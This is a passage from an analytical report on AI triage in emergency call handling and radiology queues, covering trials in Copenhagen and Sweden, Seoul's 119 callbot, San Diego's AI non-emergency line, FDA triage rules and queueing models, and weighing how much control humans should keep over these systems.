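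The ratio of 28 false alarms per overlooked arrest is rough because the two counts come from different sets of calls. Dispatchers overlooked 54 arrests among the 654 analysed calls, 22 with the warning and 32 without. The 1,519 false alarms come from all 5,242 randomised calls. Across all 1,110 arrests, the model recognised about 83 more than the dispatchers did, which would lower the ratio to 18, though CPR was already under way in some of those cases.

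Recognising an arrest also doesn't guarantee that anyone starts CPR. Dispatchers began giving instructions in 414 of the 600 arrests they recognised. At that rate, recognising 54 more arrests would have meant instructions for about 37 more callers, and fewer than 37 additional lives saved.

Letting the model rule out arrests would have been much worse than letting it send ambulances. It missed 15% of the arrests in the calls it processed, and it processed only three-quarters of the calls. If arrests were equally common in the rest, it would have flagged about 64% of all arrests, well below the dispatchers' rate. The argument for giving the model power therefore supports only letting it add responses to those that dispatchers order. This goes one step beyond the weaker rule, because the model would act on a call as well as mark it urgent.

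### Why dispatchers passed over correct warnings

Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that no empirical study has investigated why dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests that the model had flagged on their screens. She suggests that the reasons may include poor training, lack of trust, the many false alarms, and the lack of an explanation with the warning. Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have taught the dispatchers more about the system.

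Amann and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, focus most on the system's failure to explain its warnings. They argue that a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained warning can only obey or ignore it, so the system restricts her decision more than it supports it. They propose showing her which words triggered the warning, but acknowledge evidence that explanations can make a model's errors harder to spot.

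But under the protocol they describe, the dispatcher had another option. After a warning, she was to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and the answer would tell her more about the patient than a list of trigger words. Asking takes time, so dispatchers may have spent some of the 20 seconds between warning and recognition checking.

The false alarms are a simpler explanation. The trial's counts suggest that when the model suspected an arrest and the dispatcher did not treat the call as one, about 54 calls were real arrests and 1,519 were false alarms, so the dispatcher was right about 97% of the time. The system suppressed many of these warnings, but the odds were similar for dispatchers who did see them, and one who trusted her own judgement over the model's would have found it confirmed almost every time.

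Timing may have mattered too. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to observe the case first. In Copenhagen the warning appeared after 1.4 minutes on average, and by then the dispatcher had probably formed a view.

The trial gives little support for taking the decision away from dispatchers, even though warnings went unheeded. Amann and colleagues suggest that patients might arguably do better if dispatchers had no part in it, but the model missed some arrests and never processed some calls. Because dispatchers were still judging for themselves, the service kept working when the model was wrong or the servers failed.

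Dispatchers were badly placed to judge the trade-off. A dispatcher who overrides the model and is right 97% of the time has no reason to change, even if catching the remaining 3% would justify the extra ambulances. Only someone looking at the totals can weigh 28 responses against one more recognised arrest. Managers could settle that beforehand with a rule, for example that a warning always brings a full response unless the caller confirms that the patient is breathing normally. People would still control the decision, but they would make part of it when they had time to think.

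### Later deployments and trials

The service put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, although the trial had not shown a significant benefit. The date comes from *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an assessment carried out with the project's leaders.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that such models can detect arrests. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises two studies of systems already in service. In Copenhagen, a 2023 analysis found that the model detected 84.5% of arrests and that 17.1% of its warnings were correct. It linked the model's misses to language barriers, misleading descriptions of symptoms and reports of normal breathing. The last is a problem for any rule that cancels the response when a caller says the patient is breathing. A Swedish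 study found that the model recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds and dispatchers after 94. Both studies measured accuracy retrospectively, so they don't show whether dispatchers did better with a model's help. Lee and colleagues rate both at high risk of bias.

A review of research published up to August 2026 found 18 studies of AI in emergency call-taking and dispatch. Only two were randomised trials, the one in Copenhagen and a Swedish trial of a different kind of advice. The review concludes that AI is still far from routine use in this work.

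Extending the Copenhagen approach to other conditions could make the false alarms worse. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested a Norwegian model on past calls, using what people said and the patient's medical history. The model flagged 9 of 14 strokes that operators had overlooked. Its sensitivity was 81.0% and its specificity 79.6%, so it wrongly flagged about a fifth of non-stroke calls. Strokes made up 23% of the test set but only about 1% of real calls, as estimated from the number of calls and strokes in the area. At that rate, about 4% of its warnings would be right, compared with 17.8% in Copenhagen. The model's threshold has not yet been tuned, and a higher one would reduce false alarms but miss more strokes.

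The Swedish trial shows that dispatchers sometimes heed advice. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied cases in which an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the software marked the patient it rated at highest risk. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and chose whom to help first.

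With the advice, dispatchers chose the patient whom the model ranked highest in 80.9% of cases, against 54.0% without it. Some also seem to have sought the advice out, since the researchers found signs that they repeated the comparison after being assigned to the group without advice. Differences from Copenhagen might explain why dispatchers were willing to use it. They asked for the advice when they had to choose between patients, whereas the Copenhagen warnings interrupted a call. The ambulance was also going to one of the patients in any case, so following the advice did not require sending an extra one.

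The benefit was small. The ambulance went first to the patient with the worst vital signs, or to one of those tied for worst, in 68.3% of cases with the advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). Spangler and colleagues warn that just changing the random seed they used to fill in missing data could make the result statistically insignificant. They also stopped the trial short of its planned size for administrative reasons, and Lee and colleagues rate it at high risk of bias.

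Dispatchers with the advice also took less time to send the ambulance after selecting the patients, a median of 96 seconds instead of 202. They may have resolved hard choices faster or talked less with the nurses. The software coloured its mark red when the model's confidence was high and orange when it was not, but dispatchers followed red and orange marks about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). The colour deserved more attention, because always following the advice would have been right in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones.

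The researchers calculated after the trial that always following the advice would have raised overall accuracy from 68.3% to 72.2%. Following it only when the model was confident, and otherwise keeping the decisions dispatchers had made with the advice in view, would have given 71.8%. Dispatchers could therefore have kept the final say in about half the cases with almost no loss of accuracy.

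## Emergency phone lines where an AI answers first

In Copenhagen a dispatcher answered every call, and the AI only listened. In Seoul, the city says, some callers to 119, South Korea's fire and ambulance number, have spoken to an AI before reaching a person. Some American agencies use similar software on their non-emergency lines. In Seoul and on the American lines, the AI affects how soon callers reach a person, and sometimes whether they reach one, so both arrangements break the strict rule. The weaker rule might permit Seoul's, depending on what happens to callers the AI doesn't classify as urgent.

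### Seoul's AI for call surges

In July 2025 the Seoul Metropolitan Government (2025) announced that it had been testing an AI "callbot" on the 119 line since March. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul introduces AI 119 call system in national first* (2025) reports that between 12 and 24 people answer the line, depending on the time of day, and that when all of them are busy, callers normally wait in an automated queue. During a surge, the callbot can talk to up to 240 waiting callers at once. It asks what has happened and where, then puts the cases it classifies as urgent through to a person first. It also looks for clusters of similar reports from one area, which could indicate a large fire or a collapsed building.

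Even so, the worst surges would exceed the callbot's capacity. If it shares the city's 720 lines, 24 calls answered by people and 240 answered by the AI would occupy 264 of them. Another 456 callers could be on hold, and with every line then in use, the next caller could not connect.

In its first four months, the callbot took 11,434 reports and classed 2,250 of them, about 20%, as urgent. Seoul's 119 line averaged 5,121 calls per day in the first half of 2021 (Han, *Seoul 119 Calls Average 5,121 per Day*). At that rate, the callbot would have taken about 2% of the city's calls over the four months.

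The city did not say what happened to the other 9,184 reports. Its statement that urgent cases went to call-takers "with priority" suggests that the other callers stayed in the queue and spoke to someone later. But the callbot may also have ended some calls after noting the details, or merged reports of the same flooded road. The difference matters for human control. If every caller eventually reached a person, the callbot only changed the order in which they did so, but if it ended calls, someone whose emergency it misclassified may have received no help.

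The city also published no figure for urgent calls that the callbot classed as not urgent. The 2,250 is a count of the callbot's classifications, so it doesn't show how many emergencies there were. If 1% of the remaining reports were really urgent, the callbot would have misjudged about 92 emergencies.

The city could check the callbot's classifications against what call-takers and crews later discovered. If reviewers checked all 9,184 reports and found no emergencies, the rule of three would put the true rate of emergencies below about 1 in 3,000. The review would still miss callers who hung up, whether or not they found help elsewhere.

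### What was running, and who was watching

Kim Ji-su (2026), in *Seoul councillor Choi Jeong-eun calls for a clear account of the 119 AI system*, reports that Choi disputed whether the system was in use at an audit of the fire service on 5 November 2026, sixteen months after the announcement. Choi complained that the service's papers described the AI system as "in operation" when the system that takes reports directly from citizens was still undergoing performance checks before its pilot. She had also asked for clearer papers at the previous session. Hong Young-geun, the head of the fire service, conceded that its account had been unclear and promised a more accurate one.

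There were probably two systems, since one that had not reached its pilot in November 2026 could hardly have taken 11,434 calls by July 2025. In 2025 the city described a callbot already on trial for surges in calls, and a planned wider system that would also take some calls at ordinary times, with a pilot in the second half of 2026. Choi's description fits the wider system. Seoul Shinmun's *Councillor Kim Hye-ji on AI for Seoul's 119 calls* reports that in September 2024 the fire service was developing an AI to identify urgent calls and connect them, and that a councillor asked whether six months was long enough to build it. That timetable fits the surge trial, which reportedly began six months later, in March 2025.

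But Choi did not make an exception for the surge callbot, so the city may have withdrawn it or gone back to testing it, and Hong's answer doesn't settle whether it did. The 2025 trial probably took place, although every figure about it comes from the city. There is no good evidence that the callbot then went into regular use.

Accounts of human monitoring also conflict. The Korea Herald reported that staff were already checking the AI's responses in real time. The city's announcement described this monitoring as something that would happen in the future, and Asia Economy's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting* links it to the wider system. Asia Economy also printed a photograph from the city with a caption that describes callbots being monitored at the control centre. Someone may therefore have been watching during the trial, but the caption doesn't show whether they listened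 to live calls or could take one over. The city also planned an outside check of the AI's reliability with the Telecommunications Technology Association, but announced no results.

### What the caller would otherwise get

Callers who reach the callbot would otherwise be on hold, so comparing the callbot with a call-taker who answers at once would be unfair. Suppose 240 people are waiting and 48 of them have urgent problems, which is about the callbot's reported share. If 24 call-takers spend 3 minutes on each call, they answer 8 callers a minute and need 30 minutes to reach everyone. If they take calls in order of arrival, callers wait 15 minutes on average, whether or not their problems are urgent.

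If the AI correctly picks out 40 of the 48 urgent callers and puts them first, those 40 wait 2.5 minutes on average. The 8 it misses wait with everyone else for an average of 17.5 minutes, only 2.5 minutes longer than they would without sorting. The average wait across all 48 falls from 15 minutes to 5, so even a mediocre sorter does much more good than harm in this example.

The missed callers fare much worse if the surge continues. If 4 new urgent callers arrive every minute and the AI puts them all ahead, they take up half of the call-takers' time. The 8 missed callers then wait 35 minutes on average, and the unluckiest could wait an hour. If calls were answered in order of arrival, all 8 would get an answer within 30 minutes. The new urgent callers benefit from sorting, since they would otherwise join the back of the queue. Sorting still helps more people than it hurts, but someone it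 hurts could die on hold after telling an AI exactly what was wrong.

Human call-takers make mistakes too. In another report on the November audit, *Seoul councillor Kang Shin-wook on 119 calls and fire equipment in tall buildings*, Kim Ji-su (2026) describes an emergency Kang witnessed on the subway. A passenger had collapsed, and the 119 call-taker told the caller to get off the train and report it from there. When someone rang again, a different call-taker told them to stay on the line and connected them. One incident gives no error rate, but it shows that reaching a person doesn't guarantee a good decision. A fair trial of AI answering would count the AI's mistakes, urgent cases that call-takers mishandle, and callers who give up on hold.

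Control rooms can also handle a surge without an AI by sharing calls. Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, has a system that passes calls between its two control rooms. According to Segye Ilbo's *Every dispatch starts with a 119 call* (2024), the northern part of the province normally received 59 calls an hour but up to 3,212 in a surge. Sharing calls lets more people answer them, and a person still makes each decision. It helps least when a storm hits the whole province and both rooms are overloaded.

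Some emergency services reduce their load by filtering calls on terms set by people. The Tokyo Fire Department, which received about 3,200 calls a day in 2024, warns that its staff may hang up on calls unrelated to an emergency without hearing them out. A new South Korean manual comes closer to setting a rule in advance. Kim Ji-na's *Tighter management of habitual non-urgent 119 callers* reports that people who keep making non-urgent calls may get an automated voice message after repeated warnings. In one year, 95 callers made 92,936 such calls, or nearly 1,000 each, so the rule can save a lot of time while affecting few people.

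Those few may be especially vulnerable, since many habitual callers have a mental or chronic illness. Under the manual, staff must first check whether each call is urgent and send a crew if it seems to be, whatever the caller's history. This protection works only if someone hears the call before the recording takes over. Still, officials wrote the rule down and can change it, unlike the callbot's judgement that a particular caller can wait.

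A system in South Chungcheong province lets call-takers see more of the AI's sorting. Lee, in *South Chungcheong completes an AI system for taking 119 calls*, describes a callbot that takes reports during surges and puts the most urgent at the top of the call-takers' screens. The software also summarises reports and suggests questions. A call-taker who reads the summaries lower down the list might notice an emergency that the AI ranked too low, but few will have time to look during a surge. Lee also says that the system handles non-urgent and duplicate reports separately, so some may never appear on that list.

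### One call to the San Diego sheriff

American agencies have mostly begun with non-emergency lines. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports one plan to introduce AI gradually and support several languages. Since March 2026, a commercial system called Hyper has answered the San Diego County Sheriff's Office's non-emergency line, which receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day. Police1, a news site for police officers, describes how the software works, relying mainly on Captain Nathan Rowley, who runs the communications centre.

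The same people answer 911 and the non-emergency line, so every call about a parking problem or a court date can keep an operator from answering an emergency call. For example, a woman might call the non-emergency number to complain about noise next door. The software performs each of the middle steps in this example, but their order is a reconstruction.

1. She chooses the non-emergency number. This is the only sorting that she does herself, and she may have underestimated the danger.
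2. Hyper answers at once, offers Spanish and asks why she is calling. From her reply **it decides** what the call is about and where the problem is.
3. **It decides** whether to ask more. If it settles on "noise complaint" too soon, it may never hear that the noise was a man threatening his wife.
4. **It decides** whether this is an emergency, such as a crime in progress. If so, it can transfer her to the queue for 911 operators.
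5. **It decides** whether it knows how to help. If it is unsure, it also transfers her to the operators.
6. Otherwise **it decides** what she needs. It may answer her question, text her a link, or connect her to another office, such as the city police or the courts.
7. The call ends or passes to another agency, and no 911 operator in the sheriff's office has heard it.

The woman can ask for a 911 operator or hang up and dial 911. If she does neither, the software determines whether an operator ever learns of the call. This goes beyond reordering calls and breaks both the weaker rule and the strict one. The case for allowing it is that people who call the non-emergency number have already indicated that they don't have an emergency. Most are right, but some are not, which is why the agency wanted software that could recognise emergencies on this line.

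For six months, one full-time employee at the sheriff's office spent much of their time testing and training the system, which learned from tens of thousands of recorded calls. Staff tried to confuse it, then let it answer live calls for five minutes at a time, later ten minutes and eventually a few hours, while people watched and could intervene. They left it on around the clock only after it had performed well during the 12 busiest hours of the day.

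Rowley says that waiting times on the non-emergency line have halved and that operators are answering 911 calls faster. These are the agency's own early figures, and they measure only speed. He gives no figures for emergencies that Hyper failed to transfer, callers it sent to the wrong office, or any resulting harm. The randomised trials in Copenhagen and Sweden didn't measure these failures either, because they tested advice to dispatchers about calls that people were already handling.

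Small error rates would matter at this volume. Hyper answers up to 20% of the non-emergency calls, presumably without an operator, which would be at most 240 to 360 calls a day. If 1 in 1,000 of those was an emergency that it failed to recognise, the county would miss one every three or four days, and its waiting times would still look excellent.

The office could look for such cases in a reasonable amount of time by listening to 3,000 calls that Hyper had handled alone, roughly ten days' worth. At three minutes a call, this would take 150 hours. If the office found no missed emergencies, the rule of three would put their rate below 1 in 1,000.

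### Whether a caller can get past the AI

A direct way to reach a person protects callers who know they are in danger, but it does little for someone who asks where to buy indigestion tablets for a husband who is having a heart attack. San Diego's rule of transferring uncertain calls covers some of these cases, but only when the software rates its own interpretation as uncertain. If it classifies the call as a question about tablets with high confidence, no operator hears it. The county could add a rule that any call mentioning chest pain, fire or a weapon goes to an operator, however the software interprets the rest of the conversation.

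During a surge in calls, asking for a person helps less because everyone who could answer is already busy. The request can return the caller to the ordinary queue. If asking moved callers to the front, people would find out and most would ask.

A time limit has a similar weakness. If Seoul guaranteed a human call-taker to anyone who had waited 15 minutes, then in the example of 240 callers who all began waiting together, everyone still on hold would reach the limit at the same moment. Call-takers would have to leave new urgent callers waiting while they worked through the old queue. The limit would still prevent the hour-long waits, and it would suit a quieter line where only a few callers reach it. Managers can set the limit beforehand and test it on records of past storms.

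Live monitoring is practical only when there are few calls. At full capacity the callbot holds 240 conversations at once. If one person could follow five of them, the city would need 48 monitors, twice its largest shift of call-takers, and in a surge those people would do more good by answering the phones. Jung (2025), in *Seoul pilots an AI "callbot" for 119 calls*, reports that the wider system would take only about five calls at ordinary times. One attentive person might manage that, and could take over a call before the AI ended it. The city can therefore believably promise human monitoring when the AI is least needed, but would find that promise hardest to keep in the kind of emergency it built the callbot for.

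### What emergency staff think

Rowley says that Hyper is not a dispatcher and does not answer 911 calls. Some of his dispatchers worried that they would need the AI's permission to send a deputy, and he admits that the agency should have explained the system to them better. They don't need its permission, but the software still has some control over their work, because they can't send anyone in response to a call that never reaches them.

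Ambulance crews have reason to distrust any classification made over the phone. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians in June and July 2025, and 19 described information becoming distorted on its way from the caller to the crew. One had repeatedly responded to calls that the dispatcher described as abdominal pain and found the patient in cardiac arrest. The problem already occurs when people take the calls, and adding an AI might create another step at which details get lost. One clinician said that the AI tools some dispatch services already use ask only very basic questions.

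Nineteen of the 25 participants worried about AI inaccuracy, and nine worried about who would be liable for its mistakes. One expected to be held responsible for following a protocol that an AI had wrongly recommended. The interviews are weak evidence about phone lines because they covered AI throughout ambulance work and the participants were not call-takers. Interviews with 911 call-takers who pick up after an AI has spoken to the caller would be more useful.

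Police leaders tend to be more hopeful. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Christopher Ramos, a police chief in California, describes panels of police professionals and residents that met in May 2025. He reports that panelists feared system failures and misunderstood calls, but that many thought careful use would bring more benefit than risk. He suggests that the AI could manage routine calls while dispatchers supervise and step in when a call is complex or dangerous. But the AI would usually have to recognise a dangerous call before a dispatcher could step in.

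Son's *More than 100 non-emergency 119 dispatches a day* quotes a Seoul ambulance worker as saying that it is hard to tell from a call alone whether a case is an emergency, so crews go and look. In January 2026 a crew went to a woman who had reported that she couldn't move her leg. She could walk, and said she had called because she had no money for a taxi. The argument that followed kept the crew from other calls for an hour. In 2025, 49,200 of the city's 546,578 ambulance dispatches (9%) fell into the least urgent category.

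The crews' practice is expensive, and the fire service would like fewer such calls. But a leg that suddenly won't move can also be a sign of a stroke, and the caller would describe it in the same words. Sending a crew to find out takes an hour of ambulance time, while passing the caller to a person takes only a few minutes of a call-taker's time, so it is hard to justify letting an AI end a call like that on its own.

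## X-ray and scan queues, where moving one patient up moves others down

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and scans, often read images in the order they arrive. A scan that shows a brain haemorrhage may sit behind a dozen that show nothing urgent, and nobody knows until someone opens it. Since 2018, American hospitals have been able to buy software that analyses images as they arrive and flags those that suggest an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, a blocked artery or a blood clot in the lung. Most of these products look for a single condition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 such triage products, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025).

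### A notice beside the queue, or a new queue

When the software flags a scan, it can notify a doctor without changing the list, or it can move the scan to the top. The strict rule would permit only the notice, while the weaker rule would permit both.

If a radiologist opens every flagged scan as soon as the notice arrives, patients wait exactly as long as they would if the software had reordered the list. But with notices, she can finish what she is doing first, or ignore them on a day when most are wrong. If the software reorders the list, she gets the new order without choosing it and has no particular reason to look for an urgent scan near the bottom.

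American regulations put both designs in one category, section 892.2080 of Title 21. The FDA classified the first such product in February 2018 and added the category to the regulations with a 2020 order. The text, which FindLaw reproduces, describes software that helps to prioritise images by notifying a designated list of clinicians. The software does not highlight any location in the image or remove any case from the reading queue. It runs in parallel with the standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases". Under the FDA's product definition, it also passes on only the triage or notification from its analysis, so a radiologist learns that a scan may show a haemorrhage but has to look for it herself.

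To get clearance, a manufacturer must show that the triage is effective, for example that clinicians reach prioritised images sooner. The labelling must describe when the software may fail and give its accuracy, with statistical uncertainty and results for relevant subgroups. Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the FDA, averaged the figures for 12 cleared devices that look for bleeding inside the skull. On average, the devices detected 93.6% of bleeds, missing about 1 in 16, and correctly left 93.4% of scans without a bleed unflagged.

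The category therefore excludes filtering but allows delay, because a scan that drops down the list is still in the queue. The regulation's example of effective triage, faster review of prioritised images, covers only the patients who gain. The text does not explicitly require measuring how much longer the others wait.

Even these requirements are in dispute. According to comments by the American College of Radiology (ACR), a manufacturer asked the FDA in October 2025 to exempt some radiology AI, including triage software, from premarket notification if it met added conditions. Radiology Business reports in *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* that the Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, told the FDA the exemption would put patients at significant risk.

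### Why someone always waits longer

Suppose two scans are next in line and each takes 10 minutes to read. Swapping them makes one patient wait 10 minutes less and the other 10 minutes more. Any new order is a series of such swaps, so the total wait stays the same.

Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved a general version of this. With fixed staff, and reading times that don't depend on urgency, reordering a queue redistributes the waiting but can't remove any of it. For groups of patients numbered k, the law is

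Σ ρₖWₖ = constant,

where Wₖ is the group's average wait and ρₖ is the share of the reader's time that its scans take up. If all groups take equally long to read on average, the average wait across all patients is the same in any order. If they don't, reading the quickest scans first lowers the average, as Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, points out, and reading the slowest first raises it.

In a simple example, one reader receives an average of 5 scans an hour, arriving at random. Her reading times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so she is busy for an average of 50 minutes an hour (ρ = 5/6). Scans still queue because they sometimes arrive in clusters and some readings take much longer than 10 minutes.

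A new scan first has to wait for the reading in progress. The average time left on that reading, counting zero when the reader is free, is R = ρ × 10 = 8⅓ minutes. In order of arrival, the average wait is

W = R / (1 − ρ) = 8⅓ / (1/6) = 50 minutes.

Now suppose the software flags 20% of scans and the reader takes those first, without breaking off a reading. Flagged scans take up 20% of her workload, so ρ₁ = 0.2 × 5/6 = 1/6. Virtamo's formulas give

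W flagged = R / (1 − ρ₁) = 8⅓ / (5/6) = 10 minutes,

W others = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)) = 8⅓ / (5/6 × 1/6) = 60 minutes.

The average is still 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50 minutes.

An urgent scan that the software misses waits with the others, for 60 minutes instead of 50. To find the average for all urgent patients, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, weight the two waits by the software's sensitivity, the share of urgent scans that it flags. At 90% sensitivity,

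W urgent = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 minutes.

If the reader breaks off whatever she is reading whenever a flagged scan arrives, the effect is a little stronger:

| Average wait in minutes | Order of arrival | Flagged scans next | Flagged scans interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| All other scans | 50 | 60 | 62 |
| Urgent scans, at 90% sensitivity | 50 | 15 | 8 |
| All scans | 50 | 50 | 50 |

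Suppose 12 of the 120 scans that arrive in a day are urgent. If the reader takes flagged scans next, the 12 urgent patients wait an average of 35 minutes less, and the other 108 wait an average of just under 4 minutes longer. Both changes total 420 minutes. That is a very good exchange if the 108 can safely wait, and a ban on reordering would prevent it.

As with the callers in Seoul, even a mediocre sorter helps urgent patients as a group. Here it only has to flag more than 20% of the urgent scans, which is the share that random flagging would catch.

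Reading flagged scans first means that patients whose urgent scans go unflagged wait longer. This happens to about one urgent scan a day in this example, and the extra 10 minutes is only an average. About 16% of unflagged scans wait more than two hours, compared with about 11% of all scans when they are read in order of arrival. Because missed cases could sink to the end of the list and wait dangerously long, *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) tested a way of counteracting this in a simulation of chest X-rays at a university hospital.

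A second reader would help every patient in the worked example, cutting the average wait from 50 minutes to about 2 even if scans were read in order of arrival. Reordering helps mainly where there are too few readers for the work. With one reader and only 3 scans arriving an hour, the average wait would be 10 minutes, and putting flagged scans first would shorten their wait by only about 4 minutes.

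Thompson and colleagues' 2023 model shows the same pattern. In the model, the reader stops the current scan to read a flagged one, 10% of patients have the disease, and the software detects 95% of those patients. Patients with the disease wait about 36 minutes less when a single reader is busy 80% of the time, but only a few minutes less when the reader is busy 30% of the time.

### Emergencies that no software is looking for

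Unflagged patients include people who can wait and the occasional patient whose emergency the software missed. If the software looks for only one emergency, they also include patients with a different one, whose scans it pushes down even when it works perfectly.

Mastrianni and colleagues modelled this for three brain emergencies: a blocked large artery, a subdural bleed (beneath the brain's outer covering) and a subarachnoid bleed (in the space around the brain). One program checks for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeds, but none checks for subarachnoid bleeds. For the model, the researchers ranked subarachnoid bleeds as more urgent than subdural ones.

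The published text calls the resulting delay significant but gives no single figure for it. The estimates here come from putting its inputs (30 minutes a scan and the average accuracy of cleared devices) into its formulas, for one reader who is busy 80% of the time. Without AI, the average wait is 120 minutes. With both programs running, patients with a blocked artery or a subdural bleed wait less than 20 minutes, while those with a subarachnoid bleed wait about 144. The hospital has effectively ranked subarachnoid bleeds below less urgent subdural bleeds without anyone choosing that order.

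The scenario is hypothetical. The researchers took the accuracy of the subdural program from devices cleared for bleeding inside the skull in general, which could also flag subarachnoid bleeds. The problem would still arise for any emergency that a hospital's programs weren't built to detect. It also grows with false alarms. In a simpler scenario with only the artery program, patients with subdural bleeds waited less than 15 minutes longer when the program was set to help artery patients most. When it was set to flag far more scans, their added wait rose to about 50 minutes, and artery patients benefited less.

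Mastrianni and colleagues know of no earlier work that measured how long such software delays the patients it passes over, and they could not check their model against hospital records. They have published the simulator, so a hospital can enter its own case mix and staffing before it turns the software on. People could then choose the rule for ordering the queue in advance, knowing which patients it would delay.

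### What hospitals have measured

The best test of the queueing theory comes from the University of Chicago. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared 11,252 chest scans from before and after the hospital began using software that looks for blood clots in the lung. They measured the average time from the end of the scan to the first report, for patients who did have a clot:

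| | Before | After | Saving (95% confidence interval) | Saving the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends, holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

The software saved time when readers were busy and made no clear difference when they weren't. According to the model, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would have reduced the saving to almost nothing.

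This was a before-and-after comparison, and the later period, from about December 2019 to April 2022, included the pandemic. The researchers also had to discard almost a third of the original scans because staff had recorded them as ending after the report. The model matched both results, which makes it more likely that the software caused the difference, but the researchers had to assume how many radiologists were on duty.

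The study didn't measure delays to other patients, but they were probably tiny. Scans with clots made up only 0.3% of what these radiologists read, and the software would have flagged about 0.5%, including false alarms. Even though scans with clots took twice as long to read as the average scan, the conservation law implies an average delay of well under half a minute for everyone else. In the worked example, the delay was 10 minutes because the software flagged 20% of scans. Delays get closer to that at a hospital that runs many programs at once or whose software raises many false alarms.

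Thompson and colleagues summarise earlier studies of lung clots in the 2025 paper, which had mixed results. One found a significant saving of 12 minutes, while two found savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could have been due to chance. The largest effect was for clots found on scans done for other reasons. In one hospital the median time to a report on these fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, though another study found no significant change.

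Staff already hurry when they suspect an emergency, which may explain part of this disagreement. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* reports that flagging brain haemorrhages shortened the delay before someone viewed the scan for outpatients and hospital inpatients, but not significantly for emergency patients. The software may help most when staff don't already suspect an emergency.

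Patients benefit only if the rest of their care also speeds up. Thompson and colleagues (2023) estimate that saving about 40 minutes would leave roughly 11% more stroke patients with less disability, but this assumes that treatment starts 40 minutes sooner. A large randomised trial in England shows how that assumption can fail. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested software that moved abnormal chest X-rays forward for early review. The X-rays came from family doctors' patients at five hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*.

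The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34 when AI reordered the list, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But among the 558 patients found to have lung cancer, those in the AI group waited a median of 44 days from X-ray to diagnosis, not significantly less than the others. The 13 hours saved were about 1% of that wait. Treatment didn't start sooner, and the cancers were at similar stages. Woznitza and colleagues advise against using AI to reorder the list in this setting. Their result provides little evidence about emergencies, where an hour can be most of the time available.

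For strokes, the time saved does seem to lead to earlier treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a comparison with standard care in which software that looks for blocked arteries alerted the stroke team 22 minutes sooner, and doctors began the procedure to clear the artery 23 minutes sooner. Other changes at the hospital could account for part of the difference. Because the software saved time by alerting the team, the result supports sending alerts at least as strongly as it supports reordering the queue.

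Hospitals can also shorten waits for some patients without lengthening them for others by reading X-rays faster. At a hospital in Singapore, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then report the same X-rays with AI at least four weeks later. The software sorted the list by urgency and also drafted the reports, which the American triage category doesn't cover. The median time to read and report an X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. The average time from the start of the session to a finished report fell from 711 minutes to 42 for critical X-rays and from 826 to 88 for normal ones, and reordering alone could not have shortened both.

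The size of the improvement is doubtful. If the radiologists shared the X-rays equally, each read about 132, which would take less than four and a half hours at 2 minutes per X-ray. The average time to a finished report was more than 14 hours, so the first session probably included breaks or other duties. Every radiologist also worked without AI first, so they had already seen the X-rays when they used it.

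But faster reading can shorten waits. In the worked example, cutting the average reading from 10 minutes to 8 would reduce everyone's average wait from 50 minutes to 16, without moving anyone down the list. That would be a gain only if the faster readings were just as careful. The radiologists in Singapore checked the drafts and removed at least one of the software's findings from 47% of reports. But for X-rays that the software classed as normal, the median time fell to 12 seconds, and the study didn't test whether radiologists missed more at that speed.

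## Hospital monitors and control rooms, where people set the filters in advance

Unlike a scan, which waits in a queue until a radiologist opens it, a bedside alarm immediately interrupts whoever is nearby. Alarms that sound too often cause alarm fatigue, so hospitals and industrial plants hold many of them back, mostly with rules set in advance, such as thresholds and short delays. The strict rule would leave these filters in place, and how well they work helps determine whether staff also need an agent's judgement.

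### How few alarms need action

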